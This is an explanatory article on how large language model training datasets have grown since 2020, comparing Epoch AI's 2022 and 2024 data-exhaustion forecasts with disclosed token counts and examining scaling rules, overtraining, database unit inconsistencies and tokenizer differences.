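# Projected and disclosed training-dataset sizes of large language models, 2020 to 2026

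## Tokens, training datasets and the forecasts of text scarcity

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3 processed the equivalent of about 240 billion English words in 2020, and the largest training datasets now hold tens of trillions of words, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In October 2022 and again in June 2024, Epoch AI forecast how fast these datasets would grow and when they would match the supply of human writing. Both forecasts cover the years up to 2026, so readers can now compare them with the figures that developers have published since.

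### Pretraining and its quantities

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set most of those values in pretraining, the long first phase of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. A score called the loss measures how far off the predictions are, and lower is better. Later phases turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, but concerns about text scarcity are about pretraining.

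Models process text in tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the second of the Epoch AI forecasts, uses a rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token. The actual ratio depends on the text and on the program that splits it. The web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. The rule of thumb would give about 20 billion tokens for the same pages.

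"Number of tokens" can mean the dataset size, which counts each distinct token once, or the training tokens, which include repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists sources for GPT-3 that give a dataset size of about 499 billion tokens, but the training run stopped after 300 billion. The run covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered copy of the public web archive Common Crawl, but went over Wikipedia 3.4 times because the team thought it was better material. When developers repeat a lot of their data, the number of training tokens exceeds the dataset size. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that repetition had become standard practice by 2026.

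Training compute is the total arithmetic in a run, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues supply the usual estimate. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

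For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

For most large models of 2026, the compute formula should count only active parameters, the ones a single token uses. GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with a pool of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, four of which process any one token. The token uses about 3% of the experts, plus the parts of the model that every token passes through. Developers therefore report both total and active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family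 of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters for the larger model.

### How much text a model should get

A compute budget fixes the product of parameters and training tokens, but not the ratio between them. Most of the expected demand for text depends on that ratio.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential analysis of how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained many small models and found that the loss falls along smooth power laws as models, datasets and compute grow. They concluded that the best use of a given compute budget was to build a very large model and stop training it early. The ideal model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the data needed grew only as compute to the power 0.27. On those exponents, a compute budget a thousand times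 larger calls for about 6.5 times as much text, so anyone who accepted the analysis had little reason to fear a shortage. The GPT-3 team cited it as the reason for training large models on relatively few tokens. Other developers did much the same, and for about two years they trained most of the largest models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, whatever the model's size.

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the earlier advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate, close to the square root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute called for about 32 times as much text.

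The two studies disagreed so much partly because they handled the learning rate differently. This is the size of the adjustments that the algorithm makes to the parameters. Developers reduce it over a run according to a schedule, and the loss drops as it shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so their losses for shorter runs came from the middle of longer ones, before the adjustments had become small, and were too high. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this biased the fit towards model size, and they matched the schedule to the length of each run instead. They also used larger models, most with over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the earlier ones had under 100 million.

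DeepMind then tested the new advice at full scale. It trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its existing model of 280 billion parameters, but made Chinchilla a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
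| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It also needed less compute to run because it was smaller. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the Chinchilla rule for compute-optimal training, which gets the best performance from a fixed compute budget. If OpenAI had applied the rule to GPT-3's compute budget, it would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

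That one ratio should serve for small and large models alike is surprising, and the reason is in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses. With N for parameters and D for training tokens,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few tokens. On a fixed compute budget, reducing one penalty increases the other. At the best split, a small shift would reduce one penalty by as much as it increased the other. If α and β are equal, the two penalties are also equal at that point, so D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values that reproduce the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, since the ratio is about 20 when α is about 0.35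 and B is about 2.85 times A.

The two exponents are only roughly equal, so the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. In one of the three estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues, the best ratio rises by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in compute. They also had only two large runs to compare, Gopher and Chinchilla. Still, *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 tokens per parameter is close to optimal on the Pile, a public dataset that DeepMind did not use to train Chinchilla.

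On the curve that the same work fits to DeepMind's results, training with 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20 raises the loss by only about 1.5% for the same compute. Using more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio is called overtraining. It is a good trade for a developer who expects to serve millions of users, because the resulting model is smaller and costs less each time somebody uses it. The Chinchilla rule is therefore a poor guide to the most text that a developer might want. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, based on figures in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

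Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between parameter count and training-dataset size. Jha and colleagues point out that the usual tokens-per-parameter ratios do not specify whether to count active or total parameters, or whether to count a token again each time it is repeated. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, 20 tokens per active parameter would be about 1 trillion tokens, and 20 per total parameter would be 32 trillion.

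### The worry about running out

After the Chinchilla result, the next generation of models seemed to need far more data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on, and that a one-trillion-parameter model needed about 21 trillion. They noted that this was far more data than was then in use. Their own experiments never ran short of text, since every run used less than one full pass through its dataset. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) identifies an unlimited supply of fresh tokens as an assumption built into the classical scaling laws.

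Later in 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist estimated in the essay *Chinchilla's wild implications* that the stock of good text could support a compute-optimal model only about 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Epoch AI set out to improve on this estimate by explicitly modeling supply and demand, and published its forecast in October 2022 in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). The group replaced this forecast with a new one in June 2024, after revising its view of how much text is usable.

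Both forecasts concern exponential growth, which researchers usually express in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A dataset of 1 trillion tokens that grows by a factor of 2.4 each year holds 2.4 trillion tokens after one year, 5.8 trillion after two and 13.8 trillion after three. The number of tokens added increases every year, but on a logarithmic scale the yearly growth is always 0.38 orders of magnitude, because 10 to the power 0.38 is about 2.4. At that pace a tenfold increase takes 2.6 years.

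Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If developers held tokens per parameter constant, datasets would grow by half as many orders of magnitude, 0.35, or about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI has also put the growth of language datasets at 3.7 times a year. If both figures hold for the same years, developers were also raising the number of tokens per parameter. Over four years, the slower rate would multiply a dataset by about 25 and the faster rate by almost 190.

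### Size, exhaustion and slowdown

The claim that AI is "running out of data" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

How large training datasets become depends on developers' budgets, how they split those budgets between parameters and tokens, and what they think of the text they can get. Published token counts are direct evidence of this growth, at least for the developers who publish them.

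Forecasting when the largest dataset will equal the stock of text requires estimates of both dataset growth and how much usable human writing exists. Nobody can check the second estimate by counting, because it depends on how bad a web page has to be before it is worthless for training, and on how many times a model can usefully train on the same page. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI combined both judgements in what it calls the effective stock. Errors in the estimated stock have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, doubling the estimated stock postpones the date by less than ten months. Errors in the growth rate can matter more. If the stock is a hundred times the largest dataset, growth of 2.4 times a year closes the gap in 5.3 years, and growth of 3.7 times a year closes it in 3.5. Disclosed token counts can therefore be used to test a forecast's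 growth curve, but not its estimate of the stock.

Epoch AI has from the start separated the question of when text will run out from whether progress will then slow, though readers often conflate the two. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, their summary of the first forecast, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. Yet they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. That figure is informed opinion from a poll of some of the group's staff, not the output of a model. The two views are consistent because a developer who has used all the text can look for ways to learn more from each page, or have models write new training text.

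A developer can also keep adding parameters while the dataset stays the same size. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this could yield the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains levelled off. Developers can also repeat data, but the limit depends on the kind of model. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, small dense models could be trained on the same data about eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to perform worse at four.

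Researchers now often speak of a "data wall", a phrase that blurs the distinction between the supply of text and model performance. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses it for a plateau in performance despite longer training, right after citing projections that human text will prove insufficient. Those projections are about supply. Whether performance levels off depends on how well substitutes for human text work, and the accuracy of a dataset-size forecast doesn't settle that.

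## How the projected dataset curves were built

Each Epoch AI forecast consists of two lines on a logarithmic chart. A steep line shows the size of the datasets used to train large models, and a much flatter one shows the stock of usable text. The forecast date is where the lines cross. The 2022 and 2024 forecasts share this design, but Epoch AI changed the starting dataset size, the growth rate and the estimate of the stock between them.

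### The 2022 forecast

nostalgebraist's 2022 estimate has only the flat line. At 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, the largest compute-optimal model would have about 112 billion parameters and need about 2.2 trillion tokens. By the autumn of 2022 the largest language dataset in Epoch AI's records already held 1.87 trillion words, or about 2.3 trillion tokens. If nostalgebraist was right about the stock, there was no crossing left to forecast.

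Epoch AI thought there was more text than that. It started its growth line at 2 trillion words in October 2022, about 2.5 trillion tokens. From its database of past models it estimated that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, with a range of 11.2 to 20.9 months. So, with t in months after October 2022,

dataset size = 2 trillion words × 2^(t/15.8).

That is growth of about 1.7 times a year, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. The line could rise only as far as the stock of high-quality text, the kind developers then preferred for training. Epoch AI estimated this stock at 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens), with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words.

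In their November 2022 summary, Villalobos and colleagues warned that extrapolating the historical trend in dataset size was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large increase in compute had driven it. They therefore made a second projection, estimating how much compute the largest training runs would use and calculating the compute-optimal dataset size for each year. The historical projection gave a median exhaustion date of 2024.5 for high-quality text, with a 90% interval of 2023.5 to 2025.7. The compute-based projection gave 2024.1, with an interval of 2023.2 to 2025.3.

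For low-quality text, a far larger stock, the order was reversed, with the trend line giving 2032 and the compute line 2040. Presumably the compute line starts higher, because most developers in 2022 were still training on less text than the Chinchilla rule called for, and then flattens as growth in compute slows.

At the trend line's central values, growing from 2 trillion words to 9 trillion takes 2.17 doublings, or about 34 months. That puts exhaustion in August 2025, a year later than the published median. The line reaches 4.6 trillion words, the bottom of the stock range, in about May 2024, so the published median fits the low end of the stock estimate better than the middle. A test of the 2022 forecast therefore has to treat the growth line and the exhaustion date as separate claims.

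Villalobos and colleagues called their assumptions unrealistic, because the projection held trends in data use and production fixed and allowed for no major innovation in data efficiency. The projected date was repeated more widely than this qualification. In April 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported on headlines that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The researcher who led the study told Quach that AI companies would not really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. Less than two months later, Epoch AI published a new forecast.

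### The 2024 growth curve

For the new trend line, Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024. They plotted the logarithm of each model's dataset size against its date and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, meaning that datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year. To see how much the slope depended on which models were in the sample, they used a bootstrap, redrawing the sample at random many times and refitting the line each time. This gave a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold annual growth.

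They then carried that growth forward from a starting level:

D(y) = G^(y − y₀) × D(y₀),

where G is the growth factor, y₀ the base year and D(y₀) the dataset size in that year. For D(y₀) they used 10 trillion tokens, which they described as typical of the largest datasets then in use. On this line datasets pass one quadrillion tokens before the end of the decade.

The other half of the forecast again starts from compute. Putting the Chinchilla rule, D = 20N, into the compute formula, C = 6ND, gives C = 6D²/20, and so

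D = √(20C/6).

The formula gives 13 trillion tokens for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Neither model's developer had published its dataset size, so Villalobos and colleagues left both models out of the regression. They used the 13 trillion figure only to check that 10 trillion was a reasonable starting point. For 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens.

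Using the formula as a forecast required future values of C. These came from an earlier Epoch AI projection of the largest training runs, which extended the growth of 2010 to 2022 and then slowed it to allow for limits on chips, electricity and money. The projection's wide range includes, at the extreme, scenarios in which spending on compute reaches 1% of gross world product. The resulting dataset curve stays close to the trend line until about 2030 and then bends downwards.

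The compute projection has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard from June 2024, put growth in training compute at four to five times a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put it at five times in November 2026. The trend line has datasets growing 2.4 times a year, which at the Chinchilla ratio would require compute to grow almost sixfold a year, so even fivefold growth falls slightly short. The close agreement between the two lines is weaker evidence than it looks, because growth in compute produced much of the historical trend in datasets.

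Villalobos and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, averaging their probabilities rather than their dataset sizes. If, for some future year, the trend model gives a 60% chance that the largest dataset is below 100 trillion tokens and the compute model gives 80%, the mixture gives 70%. Disagreement between the models therefore widens the final range. They preferred a mixture because the trend line, though simpler, seemed to contradict reasonable assumptions about how far compute could grow.

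### The 2024 stock of text

The stock estimate begins with the number of pages in Google's index. Google doesn't publish a current total, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred one from search results. They chose 100 words, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on one page in a hundred and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took the result counts from Google's API. The counts on the ordinary search page are about half as large, so even the raw counts are uncertain by a factor of two.

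The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Combining the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that varied every input over its range gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. They based this range on two filtering experiments, one of which got its best results after discarding 90% of a sample of Common Crawl. They then raised their estimate to account for training on the same text more than once. Other researchers had estimated that repeated passes could make a dataset equivalent to 3 to 15 times as much fresh text, but the top of that range required a very inefficient number of passes, so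 Villalobos and colleagues lowered it to 5. Using the geometric mean of each range, about 100 trillion distinct tokens remain after filtering, and repetition makes them equivalent to about 400 trillion.

Epoch AI gives two different figures for the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues put it at about 300 trillion tokens in their June 2024 summary, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In the paper's main chart, the lines cross at about 400 trillion. The difference in dates probably explains part of the gap. The model lets the stock grow by up to 10% a year, and at 5% a year, 300 trillion tokens would grow to about 365 trillion by 2028.

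That growth range is a compromise. The number of internet users rises by 2% to 4% a year, while Google's index has shown no clear growth in a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. The choice has little effect on the forecast, because doubling the stock's growth from 10% to 20% a year for a decade would add 0.4 orders of magnitude, and the dataset line rises by that much in about a year.

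As a check, Villalobos and colleagues used the number of internet users and the amount each one writes to estimate how much text people have ever put online. Their estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens includes text that search engines cannot reach and serves as an upper bound. They left out private messages and closed social media platforms because the platforms' owners would face legal trouble and are unlikely to pool their text.

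The 2024 estimate of the effective stock is about 30 times the 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock, though the web had hardly changed. In 2022, Epoch AI assumed that good training text was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Curated text is scarce, so the total came to only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The evidence on repetition raised it another two to five times. Together, the two revisions give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, which is below the new central estimate.

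If Epoch AI had kept its 2022 growth line and changed only the stock, datasets would have reached 300 trillion tokens at the end of 2031. The new forecast has a median of 2028 because the new line starts higher and climbs faster. Growing from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens is an increase of 1.6 orders of magnitude, which takes 4.2 years at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The compute route gives a similar result, since compute growing fivefold a year takes 4.3 years to rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues included their uncertainty about both lines and got an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

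The lines measure different quantities. The trend line shows dataset size, which Villalobos and colleagues warn against confusing with training tokens. The D in the compute formula is training tokens, and their estimate of the stock includes a multiplier for repetition. The three quantities are comparable only if "dataset size" means something like the amount of fresh text that would be equivalent to the data used in a training run. If only distinct tokens are counted, the stock after quality filtering is roughly 100 trillion, and the trend line would reach it after only 2.6 years, in late 2026 or early 2027. Developers would have to repeat text to get the rest of the projected growth.

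### Overtraining as a forecast

The 2028 median assumes compute-optimal training. Villalobos and colleagues knew that many developers used more text than that, and they built a small economic model to ask how far the practice might go. In the model a developer sells I tokens of output at price P. Generating each one costs 2N operations, and training costs 6ND. With money measured in units of compute,

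profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND.

The developer also has a fixed compute budget to divide between training and serving customers. Sales depend on quality and price through

I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h),

where L is the part of the loss that a better model can remove, r is the sensitivity of customers to quality, and h is their sensitivity to price. Because an overtrained model is cheaper to run, overtraining pays when customers care a great deal about price.

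With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable policy is almost exactly the Chinchilla rule. Raising h to 2 gives about five times as many tokens per parameter. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the most profitable amount of overtraining grows with the compute budget and reaches about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues chose these values to explore the range and did not estimate them from sales. The model leaves out the cost of gathering text, which would discourage overtraining as text became scarce.

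For a fixed amount of compute, overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the dataset by only √k, because the model shrinks as the dataset grows. Overtraining by 5x, which Villalobos and colleagues considered a reasonable choice, therefore requires 2.2 times as much text. That is 11 months of growth on the trend line, so they moved the date a year earlier, to 2027.

Overtraining by 100x takes ten times as much text as compute-optimal training with the same compute, which would use up the stock by 2025. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens has 150 billion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about five times the compute of the largest models in early 2024, or about a year's growth. Developers could therefore have had enough compute by 2025, but they would have had to overtrain their largest models as heavily as Meta had overtrained its smallest Llama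 3 model. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version by only about 10x. Villalobos and colleagues expected frontier models to stay closer to the compute-optimal ratio, because heavy overtraining is expensive at that scale, and they kept compute-optimal training as their main case.

### The slope, the starting level and the interval

The slope of the 2024 trend line comes from notable language models, while its starting level comes from only the largest datasets. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improves on the state of the art, has more than 1,000 citations, is historically important, is widely used, or was expensive to develop. None of these criteria concerns dataset size. Applying this slope to the largest datasets assumes that they grow at the same rate as typical ones.

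Typical datasets have grown much faster. In the list of language models on Epoch AI's data page, the median dataset size rose from about 10 billion in 2020 to 7.6 trillion in 2024, more than fivefold a year. The largest rose from 1 trillion to 18 trillion, or about 2.1 times a year. In 2020 the list included many academic models trained on small standard collections of 100 million words or fewer. These were gone by 2024, which raised the median without affecting the largest entry. The 2024 regression covered only large language models, which should have excluded many of the small ones, but the same effect may still have made its slope somewhat steeper.

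The starting level is also a little lower than "largest" suggests. Villalobos and colleagues cited five models to support the figure of 10 trillion tokens. Three had about 4 trillion tokens each, Databricks's DBRX had 12 trillion, and Llama 3 had 15 trillion. The largest disclosed dataset on the day of publication was therefore 1.5 times the line's starting level, a difference equal to about half a year of growth. Any comparison between the line and the disclosed maximum includes this initial gap.

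The paper also doesn't give a calendar date for the starting level. The equation has only the symbol y₀, and the text refers to the largest datasets "used today". The figure uses model releases up to April 2024, and the forecast appeared in June, so any date in the first half of 2024 is defensible. Moving the date by five months changes every later value by a factor of about 1.4. The table gives the central trend lines in trillions of tokens, using 0.8 words per token for the 2022 line and two possible starting dates for the 2024 line.

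| Date | 2022 line | 2024 line, base January 2024 | 2024 line, base June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2.5 | – | – |
| October 2023 | 4.2 | – | – |
| October 2024 | 7.2 | 19 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 46 | 32 |
| October 2026 | 21 | 111 | 77 |

The 2022 projection's values for 2025 and 2026 are calculated without the ceiling of 11 trillion tokens. With the ceiling applied, the curve is flat from August 2025.

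The published intervals are also easy to misread, because they describe the trend rather than individual datasets. The 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude per year is for the average growth rate. After two years, it puts the trend line between 35 and 91 trillion tokens, with a central value of 58 trillion. This doesn't mean the next record dataset has a 95% chance of falling in that range. Villalobos and colleagues describe the shaded band on their chart as a 90% interval for the extrapolated median, and individual datasets vary widely around any median. Among the 2024 entries on Epoch AI's data page, the largest is 12 times the smallest. A record also depends on the decisions of one unusually ambitious developer, which a regression on 80 models does little to predict.

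The individual data points are also imprecise. Epoch AI grades its records by confidence, and even those in the best grade are accurate only to within a factor of three, which is more than a year of growth at the 2024 rate. Random errors tend to cancel out in a regression, but errors that all run in one direction would not, and resampling the data cannot reveal them.

### Competing growth rates

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for language datasets that seem to contradict each other. Its first survey of dataset trends, in September 2022, covered 79 language models and found that datasets grew by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year (about 0.2 orders of magnitude). The 2022 forecast has essentially the same rate. The 2024 paper gives a factor of 2.4 a year, and the data page gives 3.7 (0.57 orders of magnitude).

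Much of the difference between the first two estimates comes from the periods they cover. The 2022 survey reached back to 1990 and included more than two decades of slow growth in dataset size. Growth seemed to pick up after about 2014, though Epoch AI had too few models at the time to be confident. A regression that begins in 2010 gives the faster years much more weight.

The highest rate is probably due more to the sample. The list on the data page also begins in 2010, but it runs to August 2025 and is not restricted to large language models. Small academic collections lower the early end of the line, and the 2025 datasets, some of them above 30 trillion tokens, raise the late end. The list also mixes units. It gives 9 trillion for DBRX, which matches its 12 trillion tokens converted to words, but 15 trillion for Llama 3, which is its count in tokens. This changes any one entry by about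 a quarter, too little to explain the gap between 2.4 and 3.7.

At the three rates, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would grow in two years to about 29, 58 or 137 trillion. The reason the 3.7 rate is so high also makes it a poor guide to the largest datasets. There are too few of those datasets to measure their growth reliably. On Epoch AI's list, they grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September 2024, but starting five months later, with Google's mT5, lowers the factor to 2.1.

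## What a reported token count measures

A developer's report of training a model on 15 trillion tokens reflects the program that split the text into tokens, how many times the model trained on each page, and what the developer chose to include in the count. Two developers could use the same text and report counts that differ by a fifth. Some of these differences are small compared with the growth that the forecasts describe, but others equal most of a year's growth.

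### Words and tokens

Epoch AI counted words in its 2022 forecast and tokens in its 2024 forecast. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, the group's early guide to recording datasets, recommends words because a token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. By 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought tokens were the better choice because computer code has no well-defined words and word boundaries are debatable in languages written without spaces.

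The early guide uses ratios of 0.75 words per token for English, German and Spanish, and 1 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It calls these ratios "mainly guesstimates". The later ratio of 0.8 comes from a sample of 1,000 web pages, in which a token averaged 4.4 characters and a word, including the space around it, averaged 5.5. Choosing between 0.75 and 0.8 hardly matters for English. The 2022 line starts at 2 trillion words, which is 2.5 trillion tokens at 0.8 and 2.7 trillion at 0.75, and the line rises by that difference in about six weeks. The language of the text matters more. By the guide's ratios, 10 trillion tokens are 7.5 trillion words of English but 10 trillion words of Chinese, and Chinese developers have published many of the largest counts.

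The table on Epoch AI's data page lists some dataset sizes in words, including DBRX's, and others in tokens, including Llama 3's. For a dense model, readers can check the unit using the training compute, which the table also lists. Dividing compute by six times the number of parameters gives the training tokens. If the listed dataset size is about three quarters of that number, the entry is probably in words.

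| Model | Listed dataset size (trillions) | Training tokens implied by compute (trillions) | Probable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540B) | 0.58 | 0.77 | words |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 1.4 | 1.4 | tokens |
| Falcon-40B | 1.0 | 1.0 | tokens |
| Falcon-180B | 2.6 | 3.5 | words |
| Llama 2-7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | words |
| Llama 2-70B | 2.0 | 1.9 | tokens |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 6.8 | 8.8 | words |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 16 | 16 | tokens |

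Training on a dataset 1.33 times would give the same ratio as listing its size in words, but it would be odd for so many developers to have chosen that number. The problem is clear with the two Llama 2 models, whose compute implies about the same number of training tokens even though the table lists one dataset as a third larger than the other.

Epoch AI's documentation partly explains this. In early 2024, its *Epoch Database Guide* told contributors to record language models' dataset sizes in words. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates a revision of the guidance on dataset sizes to 19 June 2024, the same month as the second forecast. If Epoch AI changed the unit then, that would explain many of the later entries in tokens, but not those for Chinchilla or Falcon-40B unless somebody edited them afterwards. The units are also inconsistent in Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial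 intelligence systems*, which republishes the figures and gives the unit for language models as words in one place and tokens in another.

How much does this distort a fitted growth rate? If every entry were in words, the slope would be the same as if every entry were in tokens, because a constant factor moves a line on a logarithmic chart up or down without tilting it. A mixture unrelated to date adds a little noise. The damaging case is a table with early entries in words and late ones in tokens, because the change of unit then looks like growth. A switch from words to tokens raises an entry by 0.125 orders of magnitude. For models spread evenly over T years, with the switch halfway through, a fitted line becomes too steep by

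1.5 × 0.125 / T orders of magnitude a year.

Over the 15 years of the data page this is 0.0125, which would raise a true growth rate of 3.6 times a year to 3.7. Over five years it is 0.0375, which would raise 2.4 to 2.6. Mixing units is therefore a minor problem in a long regression, a serious one in a short regression, and worse still in a comparison of two models. The rate from GPT-3 to Qwen2.5 is 2.5 times a year when one figure is in words and the other in tokens, but 2.3 when both are in tokens.

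The table also mixes published counts with estimates. It lists GPT-4's dataset at 4.9 trillion, although OpenAI has never published its size. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's current documentation, uses GPT-4 as an example of an entry that typically gets the lowest confidence grade, "Speculative", which has a 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. The largest value in the table is 150 trillion, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is more than six times the value for gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. OpenAI published no exact count for either model, and the larger figure looks like one Epoch AI derived from an estimate of compute. Anyone who took it for a disclosure would conclude that dataset sizes rose far above the 2024 line in August 2025.

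### One text, several token counts

Even when all dataset sizes are converted to tokens, the counts depend on the tokenizer used. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Tokenizers with different vocabularies, or trained on different samples of text, split the same page differently.

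The usual way to compare them is by bytes per token. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Dividing the number of bytes in a sample by the number of tokens that a tokenizer produces from it gives the average amount of text in a token. A higher figure means fewer tokens for the same text, and a count converts from tokenizer A to tokenizer B by

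tokens in B = tokens in A × (bytes per token in A / bytes per token in B).

*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Korean developer Motif Technologies, shows how large the difference can be. Motif trained the model on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with its own tokenizer. Most tokenizers never merge across a space, but Motif's can, so a frequent phrase such as "of the" becomes a single token. The company compared its tokenizer with four others on about 23 megabytes of text. The last column below applies the formula to 12.5 trillion Motif tokens, as if all were English.

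| Tokenizer | English, bytes per token | Code | Mathematics | Converted count (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 5.68 | 4.07 | 4.55 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.73 | 3.80 | 3.86 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.70 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.61 | 3.57 | 3.58 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.51 | 3.68 | 3.54 | 15.7 |

Motif estimates that its dataset would exceed 15 trillion tokens if counted with any of the other tokenizers. This estimate is fair but perhaps slightly high, because Motif based it on English, Korean and mathematics samples and left out code, where its tokenizer has a much smaller advantage. If a fifth of the tokens were code and the rest English, the converted count would be about 14.7 trillion with either the DeepSeek-V4 or the GPT-4o tokenizer. Korean text would raise the count, since Motif's tokenizer fits 59% more Korean into each token than DeepSeek's does. Chinese text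 would lower it, and a purely Chinese dataset of 12.5 trillion Motif tokens would be only 10.4 trillion DeepSeek tokens. A single conversion factor for a whole dataset is therefore a rough guide unless the developer also publishes the mix of languages and subjects.

Villalobos and colleagues concluded in 2024 that differences between tokenizers were a minor problem. The common tokenizers they compared averaged between two and five bytes per token. On ordinary web pages, the GPT-2 tokenizer of 2019 averaged 4.2 characters per token and the GPT-4 tokenizer 4.4. The gap was larger for code. On a sample from GitHub, the GPT-2 tokenizer averaged 2.5 characters per token and the GPT-4 tokenizer 3.8, so the older one would count about 50% more tokens for the same programs.

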